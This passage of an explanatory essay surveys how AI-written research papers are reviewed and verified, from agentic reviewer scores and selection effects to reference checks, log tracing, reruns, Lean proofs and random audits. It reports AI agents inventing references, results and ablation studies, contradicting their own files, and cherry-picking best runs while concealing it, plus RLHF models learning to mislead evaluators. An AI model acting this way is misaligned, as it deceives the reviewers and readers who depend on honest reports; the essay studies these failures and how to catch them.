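| Nonexistent or false citations | 16 | 13 |

Reviewers recorded a violation in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a paper a 0 and in 2% of those that gave a 6. This suggests that finding a violation lowered the score, but reviewers may also have searched harder in papers they already disliked and missed some violations in papers they rated higher.

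The audit found problems in 27.9% of FARS papers, while FabScore found them in 10%. The two used different samples, but they also checked for different things. FabScore would mark the results of an unfair comparison as verified if the code ran exactly as the paper describes. Checking the numbers against the code is necessary, but it cannot replace review by someone who understands the experiment.

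Tang and colleagues also scored 165 of the papers with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated reviewer that reads only the manuscript. Its average score was 5.00, compared with a human average per paper of 3.23. Its lack of access to the artifacts may explain some of the difference, but automated reviewers often give higher scores than people even when both read the same manuscript. Its scores were also clustered nearer the middle of the scale. It gave 1.8% of the papers a score of 6 or more, compared with 11.4% for the human reviewers, and its average was higher mainly because it gave so few very low scores.

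### Scores with and without the artifacts

In a May 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring what the artifacts add. They gave three general-purpose coding agents a computer science topic and brief guidelines, and left the rest of the work to the agents. Claude Code ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Codex on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code on Moonshot AI's K2.5. Each agent made three attempts at each of 13 topics, for a total of 117 papers costing about $9 each.

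The Stanford Agentic Reviewer scored the manuscripts. The three coding agents then reviewed every paper, including their own, with access to the files. Finally, two of the study's authors inspected each paper and its artifacts.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript only (out of 10) | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with artifacts (out of 10) | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
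| Paper contradicted the artifacts | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False or inaccurate references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few experiments to support the claims | 26% | 41% | 82% |

When reviewers saw only the manuscripts, Claude Code's papers matched the average score of human submissions to ICLR 2025, which Zhang and colleagues put at 5.42. They also averaged half a point more than Codex's papers, even though they contradicted their own artifacts about six times as often. When reviewers also had the artifacts, the lead shrank to 0.09 points.

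The fall in scores may not be due only to seeing the artifacts, because the reviewers changed too. Different models with different instructions might have given lower scores to the manuscripts alone. The comparison lacks a condition in which the same three agents review the same papers without the files, which would have taken few resources to run.

A comparison between topics partly avoids this problem. Five topics needed only ordinary processors, while the other eight, such as computer vision, needed the graphics processors used to train AI models. The manuscript-only reviewer scored Codex and Kimi Code higher on the graphics-processor topics, by 0.61 and 0.20 points, and Claude Code about the same on both kinds. Reviewers with the artifacts scored all three agents higher on the ordinary-processor topics, though Codex by only 0.03. Greater strictness on every topic would not explain why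 the order reversed for Codex and Kimi Code.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that an agent can easily write a good-looking paper in fields like computer vision, which have familiar baselines and standard figures, but the experiments are more likely to crash or remain incomplete. This is probably the best evidence in the study that the manuscript-only reviewer rewarded polish, though it is indirect because nobody varied the polish of any one paper.

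The manuscript-only reviewer was not very good at judging human papers either. Zhang and colleagues gave it 100 accepted and 100 rejected papers from ICLR 2025. Human reviewers had scored the accepted papers 1.52 points higher on average, but the automated reviewer scored them only 0.25 points higher. Matching the average score of human submissions is therefore a rather undemanding test. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. They did not inspect the artifacts of the human papers, so we can't tell from the study how often human authors' papers contradict their own files.

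### Honest papers that did not answer the question

A paper can agree with its artifacts in every detail and still be poor research. Kirgis and colleagues looked for this in July 2026 with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked researchers who had written that paper to grade the result. These graders had spent months on the same question, so they knew far more about it than most referees would. The agent could not look up the answer because it was not yet public.

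The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 running in a program called OpenClaw, had six days, $3,000 for model use, and graphics processors for its experiments.

The system handled the engineering without human help, except for one software bug that the team had to fix. It reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The graders still rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

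Kirgis and colleagues traced the failures to five weaknesses, which they found by reading the agents' logs:

- **Poor judgement about what counts as publishable.** The agents tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, then presented the weak negative results as findings.
- **Uncreative responses to problems.** When AI reviewers criticised the design of the research, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but kept the design.
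- **Failure to abandon dead ends.** Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never started again, although they had days left.
- **Poor use of resources.** Both runs ended with more than half of the money for model use unspent.
- **Forgetting instructions.** The agents ignored rules about how long to explore and how long the paper could be, so NeurIPS would have rejected both papers for their length alone.

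The graders complained most sharply about a claim that went further than its data supported. The agent tried a few signals from inside the tabular model, and when none worked, it concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". Checking the paper against its files would not reveal the problem, because all the numbers behind the claim could be correct.

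Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresented results in the final papers. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. The agents also dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

These papers were not polished either. They scored 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity, even after the team had asked for a more readable version. One grader called the prose "dense and heavily hedged", and the personas paper had no figures in its main text. Fluent sentences evidently do not make a paper clear, at least when a model has to summarise six days of its own work. Machine-written papers therefore do not always look better than they are.

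Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders were not neutral. They knew a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team publicly doubt that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But the agent's own reviewing tool reached similar verdicts, and in fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. It listed many of the faults the graders considered fatal, among numerous minor ones. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer was more lenient and recommended acceptance for early drafts. Both agents cited those recommendations in their final reports.

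Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. It made most of the same mistakes, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days, found a real dataset to work with, and honestly reported a negative result.

### Write-ups that overstated the gain

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a test of whether AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet? Not yet, but it will claim otherwise*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model using its own previous mistakes. The models in the main test had never seen this method. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

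According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, some of the overstatement arose because the agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their working notes showed that they knew about it. Without the improper selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

Selection of this kind can make a method look better when it isn't. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, and its accuracy varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the variation is normally distributed, the best of 20 runs will be about 1.9 points above the average. A paper that compares that run with the old method's average will report a false improvement, even though the accuracy figure is real and matches the log file.

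The difference from Kirgis and colleagues' results may come from the tasks. Epoch AI's agents had to achieve an improvement, and they could easily appear to do so by picking the best run. The agents in the shadow evaluations had an open question and could write up a negative result. They also had instructions to check their subordinates' claims. Both studies had so few runs, though, that it's hard to be confident about the reason.

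The findings about capability will probably go out of date sooner than those about reporting problems. Two newer models did better on Epoch AI's task without fully solving it, but they already had information about the human method. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were making rapid gains in abilities relevant to AI research, and that these were becoming harder to measure. A more capable agent could answer questions that Opus 4.8 could not and still choose the best of 20 runs to report.

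## What happens when outputs are selected for reviewers' approval

Choosing papers by their review scores can mislead in the same way as reporting the best of 20 training runs. Even if polish makes little difference to the average paper's score, the top-scoring papers tend to be the ones whose scores gained most from polish and luck.

### Three ways to select for approval

The simplest way to select for reviewers' approval is to generate many drafts and keep the one with the best score. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that writes follow-ups to existing papers. Its developers generated six follow-ups to each of three papers and had an automated reviewer score them out of 10. One developer also read the drafts, checked the code and picked the best of each six. In one group, the developer's choice scored 6, while others scored 6.25 and 6.5 but contained more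 invented numbers and claims.

A system can also revise a paper until its internal reviewer approves, which sometimes happens by luck alone. If a reviewer has a 20% chance of approving a weak paper on each reading, ten independent reviews of the unchanged paper have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of producing at least one approval. Revision can also make a paper worse. When the reviewer in the Jr. AI Scientist project asked for more ablation studies, which test a method with one part removed, the writing agent often invented some, and the score went up. Telling the agent not to invent results helped only when it also had enough information about the real ones, and even then some invented experiments remained.

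Finally, developers can train a model on reviewers' approval. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes papers and another, trained to imitate human reviewers' scores, provides the reward. The developers' own paper, *CycleResearcher* (2024), reports a test of whether the writing model had just learned the quirks of that reviewer. A second reviewer model, trained on separate data, accepted 28.65% of the papers, only 2.42 percentage points below the first model's rate. That is mildly reassuring, but if human reviewers like polish, both models could have learned to give polished papers higher scores.

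All of this can happen without any intent to deceive. An author may believe that the highest-scoring draft is the best one, and training makes a model more likely to produce whatever scored well.

### How much of a winning score is substance

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that

score = substance + effect of polish + noise

Suppose the three parts are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, so an average paper has a substance of 0. The expected substance of a paper with a given score is then

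score × Var(substance) / (Var(substance) + Var(polish) + Var(noise))

where Var stands for variance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives this formula for a true value plus noise. A high score could have come from any of the three parts, and the parts that vary most are likely to have contributed most.

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the variances are 1 for substance, 0.25 for polish and 0.75 for noise. These sum to 2, so the standard deviation of the scores is 1.41 and the expected top score is about 3.5. Substance accounts for half the variance, so the winning paper's expected substance is about 1.8. The table also shows the results if polish has no effect or a much larger one.

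| Variance from polish | Expected top score of 100 | Substance | Polish | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 0.8 |

Even when polish strongly affects scores, the winning paper has more substance than the average paper, so selection still helps somewhat. But when the variance in scores due to polish rises from 0.25 to 4, the winning score rises by 2.5 points while the winner's substance falls by 0.7, so someone who saw only the scores would think the research had improved.

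The tougher the selection, the more polish adds to the selected paper's score. When the variance from polish is 0.25, polish adds nothing on average to the score of a randomly chosen paper. It adds 0.27 points to the highest-rated of 10 papers, 0.44 to the highest-rated of 100 and 0.57 to the highest-rated of 1,000.

If fresh reviewers scored the winner, their scores would remove the effect of luck but not the effect of polish. In the example with weak polish, they would give the winner an average of 2.2 instead of 3.5, which is still above its substance of 1.8. In the example with strong polish, they would give the winner 5.2, although its substance is 1.0.

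The effect of selection also depends on how much the candidates differ in substance. A hundred rewrites of one experiment have nearly the same substance, so polish and luck almost entirely determine which one reviewers choose, even if they give polish very little weight. Choosing among a hundred different experiments is much more useful because their substance varies.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it to a remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics, which Keith Hoskin reformulated and Marilyn Strathern made popular.

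In the model above, the correlation between score and substance is 0.71 when polish is weak and 0.42 when it is strong. A review score can therefore be a fairly good measure of substance until authors start competing on polish. The correlation falls because some authors add more polish than others. If every author added the same amount, scores would rise but the ranking would stay the same.

The score is also less informative about substance among the top-scoring papers. With weak polish, its correlation with substance falls from 0.71 across all papers to 0.30 within the top 1% and 0.22 within the top 0.01%. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that for normal distributions this correlation goes to zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly.

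These calculations assume that polish is unrelated to substance, which is unlikely. Majka and El-Mhamdi's results cover the general case. If *a* is the variance of substance, *b* the variance of everything else in the score and *c* the covariance between the two, substance's share of a high score becomes

(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

If careful researchers also write well, *c* is positive and selection works better. In the example with strong polish, a correlation of 0.3 between polish and substance raises the winner's expected substance from 1.0 to 1.5. If authors polish weaker results more, or polish their work instead of checking it, *c* is negative. A correlation of −0.3 lowers the winner's expected substance to 0.5, and with a correlation below −0.5, the winner is expected to be worse than an average paper. This can't happen in the example with weak polish, because polish varies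 too little to outweigh substance.

An invented ablation study raises a paper's score while reducing its substance. It therefore has the same effect as a strong negative correlation between polish and substance, even though it isn't polish itself.

Normal distributions also make extreme errors very rare. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the score is occasionally far too high, and the largest errors tend to occur when the true value is low. Stricter selection then pushes the expected true value towards its minimum. A fabricated breakthrough could have this effect in research, because it would score extremely well but be worthless. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* provides some experimental evidence that selection can backfire in this way. It found that true value did not always rise with the score, although it would have if independent normal noise had been the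 only problem.

### Training models on human approval

The best-known experiment on this subject, now mainly of historical interest, is reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. In RLHF, developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to get high predicted ratings.

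In one task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The team hired 35 evaluators, who had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a different small model was correct. They could run the program on their own tests. Each task had 250 questions.

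The team trained one version of the reading model with a reward model built for the task and another with a reward model based on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, a rough imitation of how the students checked programs.

| Task | Rise in approval after training | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
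|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed. Evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on them after the model was trained, so the evaluators were not putting in less effort. The reading model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that passed the students' own tests but was harder to read. Selecting for approval therefore does not always favour polish, and can favour work that is difficult to check.

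In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the study's code. During training, the reward model's input left out the passage, so it could not identify the right answer. The model being trained received only the start of the passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

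The critics reran the reading task with the general reward, using a newer Llama model and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the restored text, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not rerun the other two conditions or repeat the study with human evaluators. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check everything.

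The experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. It may be a better guide to manuscript-only review, where the judge also lacks the evidence to tell whether a claim is true. A model trained to win such a judge's approval can learn to be convincing but not to be right. The human evaluators had the passage but only three minutes to use it, and they approved more of the wrong answers.

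### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

The calculations so far treat reviewers' habits as fixed. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models authors and reviewers who respond to each other. Authors do either exploratory research or research planned around getting accepted. Reviewers either check papers carefully or rely on easily observed signs of merit, such as presentation. In each group, the more successful strategy becomes more common.

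In their main example, careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of acceptance-oriented ones, while reviewers who rely on superficial signs reverse those rates. The example values an acceptance at 1 for the author and subtracts 0.2 for producing an exploratory paper or 0.1 for producing an acceptance-oriented one. If all reviewers are careful, an exploratory paper earns its author 0.45 on average and an acceptance-oriented paper earns 0.35. If a quarter of reviews rely on superficial signs, both earn 0.40. Above a quarter, acceptance-oriented papers earn more, so authors switch to them.

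Liu and colleagues also assume that acceptance-oriented work adds to reviewers' workload. Once more than half of authors do it, careful checking is no longer worth the effort for reviewers. The community can therefore settle, without anyone cheating, into either exploratory research with careful review or acceptance-oriented research with superficial review. Both states are stable because neither authors nor reviewers gain by changing their behaviour on their own.

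A conference accepts 65% of submissions in both the careful and the superficial state, so its acceptance rate would not show which state it was in. If accepted papers have a scientific value of 1 when they are exploratory and 0.6 when they are acceptance-oriented, the average value per submission is 0.65 in the careful state and 0.39 in the superficial one.

But that 0.6 is an assumption, and the conclusion depends on it. If acceptance-oriented papers are worth 1.2 times as much as exploratory ones, the superficial state produces more value, at 0.78. The other numbers are illustrative too. The superficial state also no longer persists in the example if acceptance-oriented work does not add to reviewers' workload, which is possible if software makes such papers easier to check.

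Faster production could matter more. If authors can write two acceptance-oriented papers in the time it takes to write one exploratory paper, they earn 2 × 0.35, or 0.70, even when every reviewer is careful. That exceeds the 0.45 they would earn from the exploratory paper, so careful reviewing is no longer enough to sustain exploratory research. This part of the argument seems the most relevant to automated research systems, which greatly reduce the time needed to produce a paper.

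### When the same pressure improves research

Selection for approval can also make research better. If reviewers mostly reward substance, the easiest way to win their approval may be to do better work. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, tested a system that responds to reviews by editing the text, changing the code and running new experiments. They gave it 25 rejected and 5 borderline accepted ICLR papers. The system revised each paper five times, and an automated reviewer with no memory of earlier versions assessed every revision.

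The average score rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for the best revision of each. Scores from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, whose comments the system never saw, rose less, from 5.50 to 6.15. By the researchers' count, the system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in how the research was carried out but only 2 of 18 in the underlying idea. A version of the system that got no reviews, only the same general instruction every round, improved much less.

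Taking the best of five revisions exaggerates these gains. If an unchanged paper's score varies with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of five scores will be about 0.6 points above average by luck, which is close to the whole rise in the Stanford reviewer's scores. But average scores also rose over successive rounds, which luck does not explain. Both reviewers also read only the manuscript, so they could not check whether the new results matched the files, which is a more serious limitation.

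Vats and colleagues' system could respond to a request for an ablation study by running one, while the writing agent in the Jr. AI Scientist project made one up. A reviewer who sees only the manuscript may not be able to tell the real study from the invented one. Whether selecting for approval improves research therefore depends partly on what the system can do and on which response takes the least effort.

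Rewriting a paper is currently a far cheaper way to raise its review score than running experiments. Baumann and colleagues spent about $0.25 per paper on rewrites that raised scores by 0.45 points, or roughly $0.56 per point. The full AppliedScientist process cost about $65 per paper, or $56 to $100 per point depending on the reviewer. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different papers and reviewers, and rewriting probably stops helping quite soon. Still, an author who cares only about the score should rewrite first and pay for experiments only if they add points that rewriting can't.

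### How to tell which is happening

Reviewers' scores can rise because the research is better or because it is more polished. A second reviewer of the same manuscript may not help distinguish the two, since they may share the first reviewer's tastes. A test that can tell them apart needs a measure of substance that played no part in the selection. For a new training method, this could be its performance on data that neither the authors nor the reviewers have seen.

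An experimenter could have a system produce many papers of this kind, select the best-scoring of 1, 10 and 100, and run the hidden test on each winner. This is what the model above predicts, averaged over many repetitions:

| Papers to choose from | Score, weak polish | Substance, weak polish | Score, strong polish | Substance, strong polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
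| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

Each extra point of score brings 0.5 points of substance when polish is weak and about 0.17 when it is strong. If the hidden results did not improve as scores rose, selection would favor only polish and luck, and if they got worse, selection would be harmful.

Real review scores and test results have different units, so a single comparison between them would be hard to interpret. Repeating the comparison every year would be more informative. If a one-point increase in review score came with a smaller improvement on the hidden test each year, authors would probably be learning to please reviewers without doing better research.

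Testing Liu and colleagues' argument would take more than this. They suggest varying reviewers' workloads independently of the papers and recording how much checking they do. They also warn against using citations or acceptances as the only measure of scientific value, because these could have the same bias as the reviews. Hidden tests and replications work for some computational claims, but the value of conceptual work, including some AI safety research, can take years to become clear.

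## Checks that do not depend on how a paper reads

A hidden test is useful because good prose cannot improve a method's accuracy on data its author has never seen. Other checks examine a paper's references, files or predictions instead of its prose. Each can miss serious faults, and some require far more resources than others.

### Looking up the references

A reference check needs only the bibliography. Software looks up each title, author and year in databases of published work and flags anything it cannot find. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes an audit in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in about one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026.

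They also tried five tools on 104 references that they had verified by hand. Of these, 33 were invented or had faulty details.

| Tool | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

HalRef flagged real references at a slightly higher rate than problematic ones, so its warnings were worthless in this test. RefChecker missed only one problematic reference but flagged half of the real ones. A study that Badalova and Mayr cite estimates that 0.39% of references in arXiv preprints from 2025 were invented. Among 10,000 such references, a tool with RefChecker's error rates would flag about 38 of the 39 invented ones and 5,050 real ones. The test used only three documents, so the false-alarm rate is uncertain, but a person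 has to check the warnings.

Checking references by hand takes time. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, manually checked 464 suspicious references and confirmed that 30 were invented. At five minutes per reference, which is only a guess, that would take about 39 hours.

An invented reference suggests that the authors did not check their sources, but not necessarily that a machine wrote the paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) points out that authors can copy such references from faulty secondary sources. A clean bibliography is even less informative, because authors can run the same reference-checking software before submitting, and the software does not test the paper's results.

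### Tracing numbers to logs

Tracing a paper's numbers requires the files behind it. For each number, a reviewer finds the run that produced it and checks whether that run used the method, data and measure named in the text. This can expose invented results and missing baselines, as the audit of FARS's papers did.

Language models can do much of this work. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents each try to reproduce one result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, then audited the attempts by tracing the agents' numbers to their logs, and gave a score of zero if an agent had copied the paper's number. The agents reported 128 successes, but the audit found 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, but the audit found 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19, fewer than the 27 the audit found.

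Each audit took minutes. The auditor's verdicts agreed fairly well with human graders' verdicts, with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 would mean that both confirmed exactly the same runs.

Salunkhe and colleagues ran the agents on computers they controlled, so they knew the logs were genuine. A journal gets its logs from the author, and a language model can invent a log as easily as a table. Tracing is therefore much more reliable if the experiments ran on a system that keeps records the author can't change. Even genuine logs can mislead if the author leaves out the runs that went badly.

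### Rerunning the code

A rerun needs the code and data, and sometimes a trained model. It shows whether the code produces the reported result, but it repeats any fault in the code. The Agents4Science script that added noise to a typed-in success rate of 0.85 would pass a rerun.

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave agents the data and code behind 54 papers and asked for 221 specific results. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 93.4% right, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex got 62.1%. These rates are high partly because the team chose results that people could already reproduce exactly, except for ten that could not be reproduced because data or code was missing.

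For those ten, the right answer was that nobody could reproduce the result from the files. When the agents had only the files, both recognised this every time. When they also had the paper, Claude Code was right 63.3% of the time and Codex 90%, because they tended to take the expected number from the text. Since the paper can bias even a rerun, a venue that wants an independent check should hide the reported results from the agent and compare the numbers afterwards.

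Agents do much worse on papers that nobody has reproduced. In *RECLAIM*, the best agent reproduced 41% of results when the authors had released code, data and trained models. The best rate was 27% when the agent had to train the model and 15% when it had to write the code. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) also found that agents working without the original code struggled to reproduce whole tables and papers reliably. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so stronger agents might do better.

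With success rates this low, a failed rerun is weak evidence against a paper. Suppose 90% of papers are sound, and an agent reproduces 41% of the sound ones and none of the others. After a failure, the chance that the paper is sound is

(0.9 × 0.59) / (0.9 × 0.59 + 0.1) = 0.84

or 84%, only slightly lower than before. A success is more informative, provided the number came from a real run.

A related check is to reanalyze the same data in many other reasonable ways. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used agents to do this for ten published management studies, with a median cost of $56 and a median time of 3.2 hours per paper. It cautions against treating the findings as automated verdicts, because a result that changes with the analysis is not necessarily wrong.

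### New data and advance predictions

Independent replication collects new data, so it can expose a fluke or a fabricated dataset that a rerun of the original analysis would miss. For example, a rerun would have confirmed the original finding that hard-to-read fonts help people solve maths problems, but the effect disappeared when researchers tested new participants.

Replication is usually the check that takes the most work because somebody has to collect new data, although in machine learning it may only require a fresh test set. It can also repeat a flawed design. If the original study tuned its new method more carefully than the baseline, the new method will probably win again when someone copies the procedure. A small replication may miss a real effect.

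It is cheaper to prevent authors from selecting favourable results than to detect the selection afterwards. The author can state the hypothesis, the measure of success, the number of runs and the analysis before the experiment, and a reviewer can compare this plan with the paper. Suppose an author tests a useless method on 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one looks successful is

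1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64%. If the author has to name one measure in advance, it is 5%.

Registering a prediction works only if the author has not already seen the results. An automated system could run an experiment a hundred times overnight and register its prediction in the morning. A venue can prevent this by withholding the test data until the author submits the prediction. A registered plan still won't reveal a poor design or invented data, and it suits exploratory work badly because the researcher may not know in advance what to measure.

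### A list of claims and evidence

A reviewer could also read a table of claims and evidence instead of the prose. Ma proposes something similar, called a blueprint, to accompany the paper. It lists the paper's claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions and shows how they are connected, for example that one experiment supports a claim and another contradicts it.

Suppose a paper claims that a new training method raises accuracy by two points. The claim's entry might link to ten result files, five for each method, and state the assumption that both methods received equal tuning. If it linked to only one file for the old method, a reviewer could see at once that the comparison is weak. A prose paper might make the claim in the abstract, give the number of runs in an appendix and never state the assumption.

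Ma argues that every reader of prose has to reconstruct these connections, whereas an author can write them down once. That seems right, but dividing an argument well takes expert judgement. A language model could also produce a convincing table with false entries, and a tidy table is itself a form of polish, so the links to evidence matter more than the format. Ma has built a prototype, and a good test would be whether reviewers find more planted errors with it than with the paper alone.

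### Formal proof

Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check step by step. It accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how well the author has explained it. But a person still has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the one described in the paper. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. An author who forgets this could prove a true theorem that differs from the one in the paper.

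In 2026, OpenAI gave a committee of five experts an AI-written proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof checker Lean had verified the deduction. The committee withheld the proof from the public while it checked whether the formal definitions and theorem matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof, another fault that Lean cannot detect.

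Most AI-written proofs have not had this much attention. According to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code were retracted because of a sign error. The post recommends testing AI-generated Lean code before relying on it, and says nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's release.

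Formalising a proof can now be quick. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalise and verify a proof about the equations of fluid flow. Experts still need time to check whether a formal theorem matches its intended meaning. Douglas and colleagues were doing this for the Yang–Mills proof on November 3 and had reported on it by November 25.

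Lean can check only deductions. It could verify a theorem about a training method, but not whether anyone trained a model with it.

### Asking authors about their own papers

In August 2026, the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) tried questioning authors directly. Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief, described the trial in the journal's blog post "Asking authors about their own papers". According to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, Shah informally picked ten submissions that were due for rejection without review and invited their authors to talk.

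One author withdrew their paper, another said they were too busy, and a third arranged a meeting but did not appear. Shah met the other seven papers' authors. Only one paper's author could answer every question. For three papers, the authors could explain the main ideas but struggled with technical details. The remaining three papers each had a single author, who could not answer basic questions about the problem, the notation or the claimed results. One could not find where their paper supported key claims in its abstract.

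TMLR rejected all ten papers and allowed only the author who had answered everything to resubmit. That author acknowledged a serious error in one of the main conclusions, so understanding a paper evidently does not guarantee that it is right.

Authors failed the basic questions for three of the seven papers (43%), but this is not an estimate for TMLR authors in general. Editors had already judged these papers bad enough to reject without review, as they now do with about 53% of submissions, and Shah did not pick the seven at random from such papers. Even with a random sample of seven, the 95% confidence interval would be about 10% to 82%. The trial also had no comparison group, so it does not show how often authors with good papers struggle with such questions.

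*greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison with an automated exam. The team, which also included Shah, gave 31 researchers eight questions about a paper of their own and eight about an unfamiliar paper, with 15 minutes for each set. The scores distinguished the two kinds of paper with an AUC of 0.90. Multiple-choice questions barely distinguished them (AUC 0.595) because people could look up the answers in the PDF. 机器之心 also reports a minimum error rate of about 20%, so the exam could wrongly fail perhaps one genuine author in five. Payan and colleagues note that an author who understands a paper can still have fabricated its data.

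An interview means less when the author is a machine, because a language model can explain a paper it has just read even if nobody did the work. After the TMLR meetings, two authors who had failed the basic questions sent Shah written answers, which Pangram's detector labelled as entirely AI-generated. An interviewer would learn more by asking an automated system for something checkable, such as the file behind a number or a new run with settings the interviewer chooses. The editor could also interview the person who submitted the paper, to find out whether anyone understands it well enough to take responsibility for it.

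### Random audits

A venue that cannot afford thorough checks of every paper can choose some at random. Suppose 5% of a large batch is unsound and an audit always finds the fault. The chance that *n* audited papers include at least one unsound one is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. For 59 papers, this is

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.951

or just over 95%. If an audit finds only half of all faults, each audited paper has a 2.5% chance of producing a discovery, and 0.975 replaces 0.95 in the formula.

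| Share of faults an audit finds | Chance that 59 audits catch at least one | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 59 |
| Half | 78% | 119 |
| A quarter | 52% | 239 |

The figure of a quarter is roughly the share of planted errors that medical referees reported in the least favourable of those experiments. The calculation also assumes that audits raise no false alarms.

Audits are more useful for estimating how many papers in a batch are unsound than for removing them. If 50 of 1,000 papers are unsound, auditing 59 papers will find about three of them, even if the audits miss no faults. If 59 such audits find no unsound papers, the venue can be 95% confident that less than 5% of the batch is unsound. If the audits find only half of all faults, the same result means the venue can only be confident that the share is below about 10%.

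Audits can have blind spots, as referees do. If a venue's audits never detect unfair comparisons, the venue needs a different check rather than more audits of the same kind.

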